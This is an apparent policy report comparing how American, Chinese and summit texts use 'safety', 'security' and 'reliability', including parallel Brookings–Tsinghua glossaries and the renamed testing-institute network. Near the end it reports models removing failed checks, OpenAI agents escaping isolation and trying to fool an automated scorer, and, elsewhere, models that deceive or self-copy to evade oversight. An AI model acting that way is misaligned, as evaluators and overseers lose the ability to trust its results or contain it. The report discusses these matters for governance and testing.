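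AI makes the choice harder because both senses often apply at once. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends *anquan* guardrails, which filter what goes into a large model and what comes out. Their purpose is to stop data leaks, attacks through prompts and unwanted answers. The translation in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) calls them "safety guardrails", although English-speaking engineers would usually treat leaks and attacks as security problems. (CISS is the Tsinghua University centre that holds the Track II talks with Brookings.)

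### How translators choose

Tsinghua CISS published its first AI glossary in 2024 in both Chinese (*人工智能术语研究阶段性成果*) and English (*Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*), so readers can compare the two texts. Every Chinese phrase in this table contains *anquan*.

| Chinese phrase | Subject | Published English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全、可信、可靠、可控 | How people should be able to use an acceptable autonomous weapon | "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably" |
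| 安全、可靠、可控 | What rules on autonomous weapons should ensure | "secure, reliable, manageable" |
| 安全与隐私 | The life cycle of an AI system | "security and privacy" |
| 伦理、法律和安全标准 | Standards that human control should uphold | "ethical, legal and safety standards" |
| 社会安全 | A condition for developing AI | "social security" |

Both phrases about weapons come from a working paper the Chinese government issued in 2022, yet in one *anquan* became "safely" and *kekong* (可控) became "controllably", while in the other they became "secure" and "manageable". *Kexin* (可信), normally "trustworthy" in English texts on AI, became "credibly", so an English reader might not recognise a term that governments have argued over for years. The Chinese phrase translated as "social security" is about protecting society, though the English will make many Americans think of pensions.

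One research centre's translations are a reason not to read too much into the English version of a Chinese text, though they cannot show how diplomats' interpreters work. Where the English version uses "secure", the Chinese author may have been thinking of attackers, accidents or both, and the translator may have picked the word because it sounded right beside "reliable".

Like Chinese, German (*Sicherheit*), Spanish (*seguridad*), Portuguese (*segurança*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) have a word that covers both safety and security. French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but the distinction between them does not match the English one. Britain's change from an AI Safety Institute to an AI Security Institute is therefore hard to express in much of the world. In Spanish, for example, the usual translation of both names is the same.

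### The formula "safe, reliable and controllable"

Chinese officials often use *anquan* in a set phrase, *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). In the official English text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, the goal is to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". CISS's translation of the 2025 framework renders the same words as "safe, reliable, and controllable". According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xi called for AI to be "secure and controllable" in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai and devoted one of the speech's four main parts to "AI safety".

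China's official formula uses *kekao* ("reliable") alongside *anquan* ("safe" or "secure") and *kekong* ("controllable"). If the two countries promised only reliable AI in a joint text, they would leave out the other two terms. CISS defines *kekong* as people's ability to direct, supervise, suspend or terminate what an AI system does, which is close to what other countries discuss as preventing loss of control.

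The 2025 framework uses "safe, reliable, and controllable" to address extreme risks, though an American official who read only those three adjectives might think that China wanted to talk about product quality. The passage containing the phrase calls for principles that cover technical safeguards and the alignment of AI with human values. It also calls for strict prevention of uncontrolled risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity".

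### What 44 documents had in common

Two governments can agree in substance while using different words. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, presented at a computing conference in 2025, Saad Siddiqui and seven colleagues looked for such agreement in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country describes its priorities to people at home. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the texts in the original and marked 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American.

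The team sorted the passages into categories of risk and of governance, adapted from an archive of AI rules at Georgetown University. Two team members then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each category, and resolved disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement but also key differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

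| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

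The strong result on reliability rests on few sources. For the United States, Siddiqui and colleagues cite NIST's framework, which uses the standard engineering definition. For China, they cite the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and a think tank linked to it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Both use the term similarly and want standards for it, and a Chinese standard on the security of machine learning already requires reliability tests. These bodies are influential and their texts agree, but the evidence fills only a few lines.

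Robustness received a lower rating, "moderate", although the researchers found no clear disagreement. They again used NIST's definition as the American source. The Chinese sources were a white paper by the technology company Alibaba and an older one from industry, and both mentioned robustness among the problems that come from not being able to see how a model works. The researchers could not tell whether the Chinese texts used the same definition as NIST. The lower rating may therefore reflect a shortage of Chinese definitions more than a difference of opinion.

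The United States and China did differ over dangerous capabilities. CAICT tested whether models gave advice on hazardous chemicals, but it treated this as one of more than 20 kinds of forbidden content, in the same group as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused instead on how much AI would add to what a would-be weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A chatbot that repeated a dangerous passage from a textbook found in any library would fail a test for forbidden content but do fairly well by the American standard, because it added little. A model that helped an expert solve an unfamiliar problem without using any forbidden words might pass the content test but do badly by the American standard.

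American texts also discussed AI that copies itself or evades human oversight much more than Chinese texts did, although the team found some Chinese concern about both. Few Chinese texts treated AI's ability to persuade people as a danger, whereas American developers explicitly listed it as one. China, however, already had a detailed standard for adversarial testing, which called on providers to test against both attackers who can see only a model's inputs and outputs and attackers with full control of its internal workings.

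### How far the study supports "reliable"

The American and Chinese passages in the collection come from different kinds of sources. Executive bodies of the US government produced 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85%, and the team drew heavily on the Biden order. Companies produced 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, or 48%, compared with 12% of the American ones. Some of the agreement between "the United States" and "China" is therefore agreement between the American government and Chinese firms. This matters more for robustness, where the Chinese sources came from industry, than for reliability, where the main sources on both sides were official.

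The team collected the documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis that June. President Trump has since rescinded the Biden order, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. NIST's definition of reliability did not depend on the order, so this finding is probably less outdated than those on dangerous capabilities and evaluations. The researchers also did not formally measure how often coders working separately agreed. They relied on discussion and on an editor's sample checks, so other readers might separate "strong" from "moderate" differently.

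A larger limit is that the study's list of risks has entries for reliability, robustness and dangerous capabilities but none for "safety". The study therefore cannot show that "reliable" is better common ground than "safe". Both countries had already accepted "safe" in international texts, including the Bletchley Declaration and the American-led UN resolution, which China co-sponsored.

The study supports a narrower but still useful conclusion, that American and Chinese engineers who met to discuss reliability would probably not need to spend long defining it. The researchers recommend talks in standards bodies on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, limited to the safety of commercial products. These would not replace talks about the most serious risks, and the researchers recommend that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and the theft of models separately. They add that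 the topics on which the two countries have common ground are not necessarily the most valuable ones to discuss.

### Why Brookings and Tsinghua wrote two glossaries

The 14 rounds of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua started by discussing how AI fails rather than by defining terms. In *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a recorded Brookings discussion, Chris Meserole, who helped to set up the talks for Brookings, said that each side wrote memos early on about the ways AI can go wrong. He thought these were among the most useful things the group did. If one country's armed forces believe that the other's do not understand how AI fails, they may expect the other country to deploy weak systems quickly, and may feel pressure to do the same.

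The group kept its work private for the first few years. Later it used war games in which an AI system caused an accident and participants did not know which country owned it. They could then discuss how to prevent the accident before anyone had to defend their own side. Most of this discussion concerned what engineers would call reliability, though the group did not need to use that word.

In a working group on terminology, each side wrote its own glossary to show the other exactly what it meant. Brookings (2024) calls these "parallel glossaries" and says none of the American definitions is official. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a China Daily report, describes a "shared glossary" that gives experts a common framework. Brookings' description is more accurate, because the two lists share many headings but few of their definitions are identical.

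| Published | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | First glossary, mostly on weapons and command | First glossary, with 26 numbered entries |
| March 2025 | Nine more terms, including catastrophic risk and escalation | Part I of a glossary on AI risks, also nine terms |
| January 2026 | One more term, evidently "loss of control" | Part II, on "loss of control" |

Some participants had hoped for a joint text. Xiao said in 2025 that they had been encouraged by the joint nuclear glossary that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. Progress on AI was slow too. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms at their 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, and each then defined nine of them.

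Parallel lists let Brookings and CISS leave the differences visible and avoid choosing between official definitions. The Americans took many of their definitions from Pentagon publications, and the Chinese took many of theirs from national standards, military dictionaries and government position papers. A joint list would have required one side to abandon its government's wording, which unofficial experts have no authority to do. European and American officials faced the same problem with their joint vocabulary and sometimes solved it by combining definitions that did not fit together.

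The glossaries' effect is hard to judge. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the talks, credited the glossary with helping to bring about the agreement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024. The timing fits, since the glossary had appeared three months earlier. But Forrest had a reason to think well of the project, and nobody at the event offered evidence that either leader's staff had used the glossary. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said only that the talks had found agreement on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it.

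### Three pairs of definitions

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Taken from the Defense Department: explicit uses, with tests of safety, security and effectiveness within them | The system keeps working in line with its goals under various conditions, resists malicious attacks to some extent and has a fallback for serious problems |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, including because of misalignment or its capacity to deceive, improve or copy itself | The system does not operate in line with the objectives people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in it |
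| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a properly tested weapon | People confirm critical steps, such as checking the target and launching the strike |

Both definitions of reliability are wider than the usual engineering one. The American definition includes safety, but only within the uses that the department has defined. The Chinese definition includes resistance to attack, which engineers would normally call robustness or security. Suppose a hacker sends a drone off course during a test of its navigation system. This would count against the system's reliability under the Chinese definition. It would count under the American one only if the defined use included exposure to hackers, as a military use probably would.

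The translation hides a further difference. In English, CISS writes that a reliable system operates in line with its "intended goals", whereas the Chinese phrase, 预设目标, means goals that somebody has set in advance. The chatbot that learned to reassure patients because its developers rewarded high ratings shows why this matters. It is pursuing the goal they set, but not the one they intended. A reader of the English version would have better grounds for calling it unreliable. (Both versions also require the system to achieve the desired results, which may lead to the same verdict.)

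The Chinese definition of "loss of control" is much broader than the American one because of the word "or". A warehouse robot that keeps putting boxes on the wrong shelf is not operating as people intended, so on a literal reading it is out of control, even if a worker can switch it off. Under the American definition, the robot is performing badly but is not out of control. The Chinese entry also includes cases in which terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. American specialists would call that misuse, since the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asked.

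Tsinghua CISS presents the definition as a first attempt, because Chinese writing on AI had no established one. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the entry, suggests borrowing from international law, which has two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means helping to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, in addition to funding or equipping it, while "effective control" requires direct orders for particular acts. A company might likewise have overall control of its AI agents without effective control of everything they do. The two sides might find this distinction easier to agree on than a single threshold, though neither glossary adopts it as the definition.

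The American definition of "meaningful human control" is more demanding than the Chinese one. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour, with ten seconds' information about each, could satisfy the Chinese definition by confirming every strike, but would probably fail the American one, which requires an informed decision. The Chinese authors note that scholars use the phrase but that it is not an official military term. Their Chinese heading for it is also closer in meaning to "purposeful human control."

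### The words that neither side defined

Neither the American list nor the Chinese glossaries of 2024 and January 2026 have an entry for "AI safety" or "robustness". The nine terms each side defined in 2025 do not seem to include them either, judging by the American list. Both countries' first glossaries place reliability under trustworthy AI rather than treating it as a separate subject. So neither side has used the project to promote "reliable" as the name for the whole field.

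The lists began with weapons and chains of command, which may be why "AI safety" is missing, but the experts have defined much of what it covers under other headings. The American list, for example, defines catastrophic risk as permanent harm to at least 20% of a country's population or the loss of half of its infrastructure or habitable land. By that standard, a disaster that killed ten million Americans would not be catastrophic on the basis of those deaths alone. There is also no entry for robustness, which is harder to explain because a system's behaviour under attack or in unfamiliar conditions matters a great deal in war. The Chinese entry on reliability covers part of what robustness means.

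The Chinese participants did not treat "safety" as a word to avoid. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert on the Tsinghua side, contrasted AI with the long dispute over state behaviour in cyberspace, where governments accused each other of breaking norms that were hard to verify. He thought the focus on safety in AI was a good start because it was more technical and because no country wants AI to get out of control. People who favour "reliable" usually make the same argument for that word. Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese definitions, noted in a 2025 article for Tsinghua CISS that China promotes the phrase "AI safety is a global public good", partly to argue that a few rich countries should not monopolise the subject. "Safety" therefore has a political use in China too, though a different one from its use in Washington.

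### Official talks, from Geneva to Beijing

According to the White House, the first official talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, were about "AI risk and safety", and the American delegation stressed that AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The words "reliable" and "robust" do not appear in the American account. The clearest match between the American phrase and the Chinese formula was *anquan*, which covers both "safe" and "secure", so the slogans alone offered common ground on safety but not on reliability.

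"Misuse" turned out to be harder to share, as the American complaint about China in Geneva showed. Chinese experts who write about misuse often limit it to non-state actors. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a report that followed talks with Brookings and another organisation in Munich, deals with misuse by groups such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Xiao also describes the International AI Safety Report's category of malicious use as misuse "by nonstate actors", although the report does not limit it to them. The limit lets both governments oppose misuse without either being a suspect, whereas a joint promise to prevent "misuse" without it would invite each to accuse the other.

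The most specific agreement so far used none of the disputed adjectives. When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is short and can be understood without agreed definitions, but it leaves open whether the AI that advises the decision-makers has to be safe, reliable or robust. An advisory system that often raised false alarms would be permissible as long as a person made the final choice.

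Contact continued after Trump returned to office. Xiao and colleagues report that after Xi and Trump met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would pursue AI cooperation that benefits both countries. In Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. Xiao observed in early September that more than two years had passed since the last official conversation and Beijing had not yet published a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. By then the American side was also using different vocabulary. The White House had issued two documents on AI "security" in June, while Xi had spoken of AI "safety". Xiao treated the documents and Xi's remarks as signs that the two governments were moving closer together, which is a natural reading for a Chinese speaker because Chinese has one word for both "safety" and "security".

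### "Super intelligence" and the planned November round

At the September 2026 summit, the governments disagreed over what to call the technology. Washington said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, which is different from adopting it.

The names could lead to different agendas. "Super intelligence" usually refers to future systems that would far exceed human abilities. Participants in a dialogue limited to such systems would have little reason to discuss a hospital chatbot that gives wrong doses, whereas a dialogue on artificial intelligence could cover both. The American name is also odd given Vance's and Kratsios's complaints about speculative risks, because it refers to the most speculative kind of AI. Yet the two statements otherwise match, which suggests that neither side was willing to lose the dialogue over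 the name.

The agenda that Scott Bessent outlined in November (tests before release, human judgment in command and a direct line for serious incidents) did not depend on the words "reliable" or "safe". But officials could agree that every model should pass a test before release and still have very different tests in mind. Comparing the tests would expose the differences that Siddiqui and colleagues found in those from 2024, when Chinese tests concentrated more on politically sensitive content and American ones on capabilities that threaten national security.

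It is unclear whether the round of talks due by November took place as a separate meeting, or what it produced. Bessent was describing what he expected, and Xi was stating a principle when he called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. Neither statement is evidence that the two governments have exchanged any tests.

The direct line would need shared definitions most urgently. Xiao warns that in a crisis a government may have little time to distinguish a technical failure from a deliberate attack. A Chinese message reporting an *anquan shijian* could mean either unless the sender specified which. The two glossaries also define loss of control differently, which affects when to call. By the Chinese definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026 as soon as they stopped pursuing the objectives it intended. By the American definition, it depends on whether OpenAI was unable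 to oversee them or had failed to notice what they were doing, which may take days to establish. An agreement to report any AI system that enters another organisation's computers without permission would avoid the problem, because officials could apply it without deciding whether the cause was a fault, an attack or a loss of control.

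## What happened to summit agreements and joint testing when "safety" was dropped?

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI summit, the AI Safety Summit (2023), which said that people should develop and use AI "in a manner that is safe". Both countries also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, the main text from the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit (2026). That declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "risk".

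Two summits came in between, in Seoul and Paris. At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and a day later their ministers adopted the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The AI Action Summit in Paris produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers only civilian uses of AI. *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, from HRD, a magazine for personnel managers, lists the Paris priorities.

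### How the wording changed

| Text | Operative words | Main subjects | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "safe", "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | Misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | "safe, innovative and inclusive" | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals | 10 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK but not China |
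| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Thresholds for severe risk; weapons; evasion of human oversight; access to AI | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | Market concentration, jobs, sustainability, international governance | 61 to 64, including China but not the US or the UK |
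| New Delhi, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | Access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency | 92, including the US, the UK and China |

The Seoul ministers were the most specific about danger. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They said such risks could come from a model's ability to give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or from its ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Their statement also lists robustness, meaning whether a model's safeguards withstand attack, among several things to check when judging its risk. The ministers therefore treated robustness as part of safety rather than a substitute for it.

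The New Delhi text deals with dangers in one short passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Part of it resembles a sentence from Bletchley, though this may be a coincidence. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent. In 2026, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important. The New Delhi wording is much less specific. The Bletchley phrase referred to the misuse and loss of control described just before it, but no such description precedes "security aspects", so the term could cover problems as different as a rogue AI agent and a weak password.

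"Robust" appears twice in the New Delhi text, once about AI and once about internet infrastructure. "Reliable" does not appear, and "voluntary" appears ten times.

Like the other summit texts, the New Delhi text was not a binding treaty, but it differed in what governments said they would do. At Bletchley they resolved to support a network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI, and put tools for safety testing on their agenda. In New Delhi they mostly "took note" of voluntary charters, guides and websites. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, cites Amnesty International's complaint that AI summits have produced "soft governance instruments" and no meaningful action. That criticism covers the whole series, including the summits that used the word "safety".

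The summits' titles changed well before their texts did. The Bletchley governments expected "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later summit in the series used that name. In May 2024, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office, the Seoul leaders called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". The Seoul summit had also dropped "safety" from its own title, yet it produced the most detailed text on extreme risks, so changing the title did not by itself weaken the agreement.

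### Who signed, and why the totals mislead

Counts of the New Delhi endorsers differ because governments kept joining. The endorsers at release were 86 countries and two organisations. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) gives 89 endorsers, and CPPR gives 91. India's foreign ministry later listed 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. If the EU and the fund were also the two organisations at release, four countries joined afterwards.

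The New Delhi text, which omits "safety", had three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, but that declaration was open to the countries at a small meeting. The Seoul session that produced the leaders' text was also small, with only 11 leaders' delegations. Paris is a better comparison for New Delhi, because over 100 countries took part in each summit. The Paris statement had 61 signatories according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and 64 according to HRD. New Delhi therefore won broader support from a similar number of participants.

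Of the 29 original signatories at Bletchley, 27 also endorsed the New Delhi text with its new wording. Only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list, and Nigeria may not have objected to the text, since it endorsed one of the summit's other documents. Another 63 countries that had never joined the Bletchley text endorsed the New Delhi one, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, which rarely sign anything alongside the United States.

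The American and British signatures are harder to explain. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the Paris statement did not give "enough practical clarity on global governance", and the Americans refused to sign it for very different reasons. Yet Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not contain the word "governance". Either the spokesperson did not give the whole reason, or British officials thought that a text mainly about sharing technology did not need the same clarity.

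The United States had a reason unrelated to the word "safe" to prefer the New Delhi text to the Paris one. DGA Group reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House told the summit that his government opposed any international mandate to govern AI, and the New Delhi text left out one of the Paris priorities, coordination in international governance. It also dropped "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical" from the Paris list of adjectives, along with "safe". Because so much changed at once, the return of the United States cannot be credited to any one change.

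China's record offers even less support for the idea that "safety" keeps countries away. China signed the Bletchley and Paris texts, which contained "safe", and the New Delhi text, which did not. It did not join either Seoul text, including the ministers' statement, which has the most detail about severe risks, but its reasons are not public.

### Did an "AI Safety Commons" become the "Trusted AI Commons"?

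The most direct claim that negotiators removed the word "safety" concerns a shared library of testing tools. DGA Group, a consultancy that advises companies on public policy, wrote in February 2026 that India had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" and that it became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. DGA Group did not say how it knew this, and no other source for the earlier name has been found.

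Earlier documents neither confirm nor rule out the claim.

| Date | Document or speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Event of the summit's working group in Chennai | "Safe & Trusted AI" |
| Early February 2026 | Head of India's AI programme | "Trust Commons" |
| 10 February 2026 | Revised draft of the declaration | "Trusted AI Commons", under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" |
| 19 February 2026 | Final declaration | The same as the draft |

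The December event was CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), held at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Its organisers wanted AI that was "technically reliable and socially safe", using the two words for different qualities. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety* reports an interview in which Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's AI programme, spoke of a "Trust Commons" with tools against bias and deepfakes.

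The draft is the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which the Council's staff sent to member states six days before the summit opened in New Delhi. Its passage on secure and trusted AI is word for word the one leaders later endorsed, so any renaming had happened by 10 February. An earlier version must exist, because the file is labelled "revised".

The move from "safe" to "secure" is better documented than the renaming of the Commons. The preparatory group was called Safe and Trusted AI, while the declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the group, said in a podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), that members had discussed the wording and the mechanisms but had never disagreed about the substance. He did not mention a change of name.

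Ravindran also defended the summit's emphasis, arguing that it would have been a mistake to open a discussion in the global South with a tiny probability of human extinction when AI could improve basic health care and schooling. He preferred "trust" to "safety" as the broader term, because it also requires that people can see a system is safe. He estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with safety and related matters, but he counted access and cross-border collaboration among them, so the figure is a poor measure of how much attention extreme risks received. DGA Group found that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but were largely absent from the leaders' public discussions.

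The Commons is largely about safety, whatever its original name. CPPR describes an open collection of benchmarks, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Countries with few specialists could borrow these tools and adapt them to their own rules. For example, a ministry in Tanzania could check whether an AI system for awarding government contracts treats bidders fairly, without designing its own test.

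CPPR counts 22 countries and UNICEF among the endorsers of the Commons, including Britain, France, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria, but not the United States. American officials did accept the sentence in the declaration that recognises the Commons, but it committed them to nothing. If someone removed "safety" from the name to please Washington, the change helped at most to secure American acceptance of that sentence.

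Funding may affect the Commons more than its name does. India had also proposed a common fund for the summit's initiatives, but by June 2026 Ravindran said the Commons had not received enough budget commitments to develop anything new. It had still not launched, and would start as an India-hosted catalogue of other people's tools.

He was equally frank about his group's guidance note on national AI policy, which has 22 endorsers. He said almost none of them would have supported the note if it had been prescriptive. This is some of the best evidence from the summit about what makes governments sign, and it concerns the strength of the obligations rather than the adjectives used to describe AI.

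Agreements with companies changed in both name and subject. In Seoul, the leaders noted developers' "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". In New Delhi, 13 companies endorsed what DGA Group calls the "Frontier AI Impact Commitments". They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI at work and to improve testing in more languages. Ravindran considers the usage data a first step, because a government cannot plan for lost jobs without knowing who uses AI and for what. The data would be useful for that purpose, but it would not show whether a model can help to build a weapon.

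### The institute network under its first name

The network of government testing institutes grew out of the same summits. At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which suggested that institutes could share information about models, monitor harms and safety incidents, and build tests together. Six months later, in San Francisco, the institutes set out four priorities in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024): to research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, develop common testing practices, agree on guidance for tasks such as interpreting test results, and include countries at every level of development.

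The mission statement mentioned joint tests only as a possibility, but members ran three in the network's first year. In the first, a pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same questions to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. The questions covered academic knowledge, use of several languages and whether the model invented facts that were not in a document it had been given. Singapore and Japan led the second, which checked whether Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 refused harmful requests in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The models' protections were somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The third tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

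The pilot measured whether a model gave correct answers, which an engineer would call a test of reliability. The institutes ran it under the name "safety" without apparent difficulty. The second exercise tested safeguards against misuse, so within a year "safety" had covered both kinds of work.

### The renaming in San Diego

Members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and confirmed the network's new name, which refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The UK government described this as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities at a time of rapid progress in AI, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. In its statement, the government linked testing to public trust, and trust to jobs and business, but gave no reason for leaving out "safety". The trade press noticed the omission at once, for example in MLex's *International Network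 of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

American officials gave quite different reasons from the British for belonging to the network, though the word "measurement" suited both. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The 2024 mission statement had instead referred to sharing AI's benefits among countries at all stages of development. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, though CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

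The network listed the same ten members in July 2026 as in November 2024, and China is still outside it. So far, the neutral, technical name has not brought in any country put off by "safety". The network has also kept the United States, which might have been the member most likely to leave. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and says that the network's conclusions reflect many of CAISI's own projects. Keeping the United States involved may have been the main benefit of the new name, though no member has said so publicly.

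### What stayed, what was added and what disappeared

The network published two main documents in 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* appeared in February and sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions. The guidance from NAAIMES followed in July. The table compares both with the 2024 mission statement.

| Topic | Mission statement, 2024 | Documents of 2026 |
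|---|---|---|
| What advanced AI can do | Research on "risks and capabilities" | Detailed advice on measuring capabilities |
| How AI could cause harm | A central subject | Whether tests need a theory of harm is an open question |
| Joint tests | Possible, along with sharing of national results | No new joint test mentioned |
| Interpreting results | Given as an example of shared guidance | Outside the scope of the July guidance |
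| Ways to reduce risk | Part of the shared understanding that members sought | No advice, though testers should record whether safeguards are switched on |
| Languages and cultures | Recognised as important | One of the eight points of agreement |
| Developing countries | A separate priority | Little beyond the advice on languages |
| Business adoption and outside testers | Benefits of AI mentioned in general terms | The stated purpose of the July guidance |
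| Models that cheat or recognise tests | Not mentioned | Advice on detecting both |

Some of these differences would exist whatever the network called itself, because a founding statement describes ambitions and a manual gives instructions. The changes are more telling where the later documents explicitly set a subject aside.

The July guidance covers automated tests of what a model can do, in which software marks the answers. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person compared with a tool such as an internet search. The excluded methods are the most relevant to misuse and misalignment. The guidance does not cover even automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so it would not apply to the network's second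 joint test.

The network explains the narrow scope by saying that automated tests are probably the first that a new testing organisation will run, and that later guidance may cover the other methods. UK AISI reports that members plan to turn to agents next. If they do, the gap will have reflected the order in which the network did the work. Critics of the renaming will have a stronger case if the network is still publishing only capability guidance in 2028.

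The most consequential open question is whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how what they are measuring could lead to real harm. Some attendees in San Diego pointed out that tests do not always measure risk, for example when someone compares models' scores on a public benchmark. But for an institute founded to study dangers, the connection between a test and a harm used to be the reason for testing.

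A small calculation shows why testers cannot avoid the question for long. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer system on 20% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Its average score is 20%. Evaluators often report a different figure, called pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and ten attempts, the score is about 89% if one success is enough to count the task as solved, but below 1% if more than half of the attempts must succeed.

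All three figures describe the same model. An attacker needs to get in only once, so a police force should look at the 89%. A company that wants the model to test its own defences needs consistent results and may care more about the lowest figure. Under the guidance, evaluators should pick the method that matches what they intend to measure and document the choice, which is sound advice. But anyone measuring danger still needs an idea of how the harm would happen before choosing a figure, and this brings the risk model back into the work without the network's agreement.

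Members wrote dedicated papers on only three of the five open questions. According to UK AISI, these papers accompanied the July guidance. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about what information to share, and France's about what to do first when money is short. The questions about risk models and report templates did not get their own papers, although Singapore's paper begins with identifying the relevant risks. Canada's institute recommends openness in general but secrecy for test materials on weapons and cyberattacks, which suggests that the network was still concerned about danger.

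The network's newer technical advice is useful for safety, although the word "safety" appears in it almost only in the names of organisations and the titles of other works. One rule requires evaluators to separate the questions they use to adjust a test from those they use for the final score. With a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a team might study five by hand, use about 750 to refine its instructions to the model, and keep the remaining 245 unseen until the end. Without this separation, the team may fit its method to the questions it has already used and report an ability that disappears on new ones.

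The guidance also warns that models find loopholes, such as looking up the answers online or removing a check they have failed. It recommends isolating the test environment and reading records of what the model did. The Hugging Face incident happened the same month, after OpenAI's agents had got round their isolation and tried to fool the automated scorer. Measuring carefully and preventing serious harm overlap, whatever an institution calls them.

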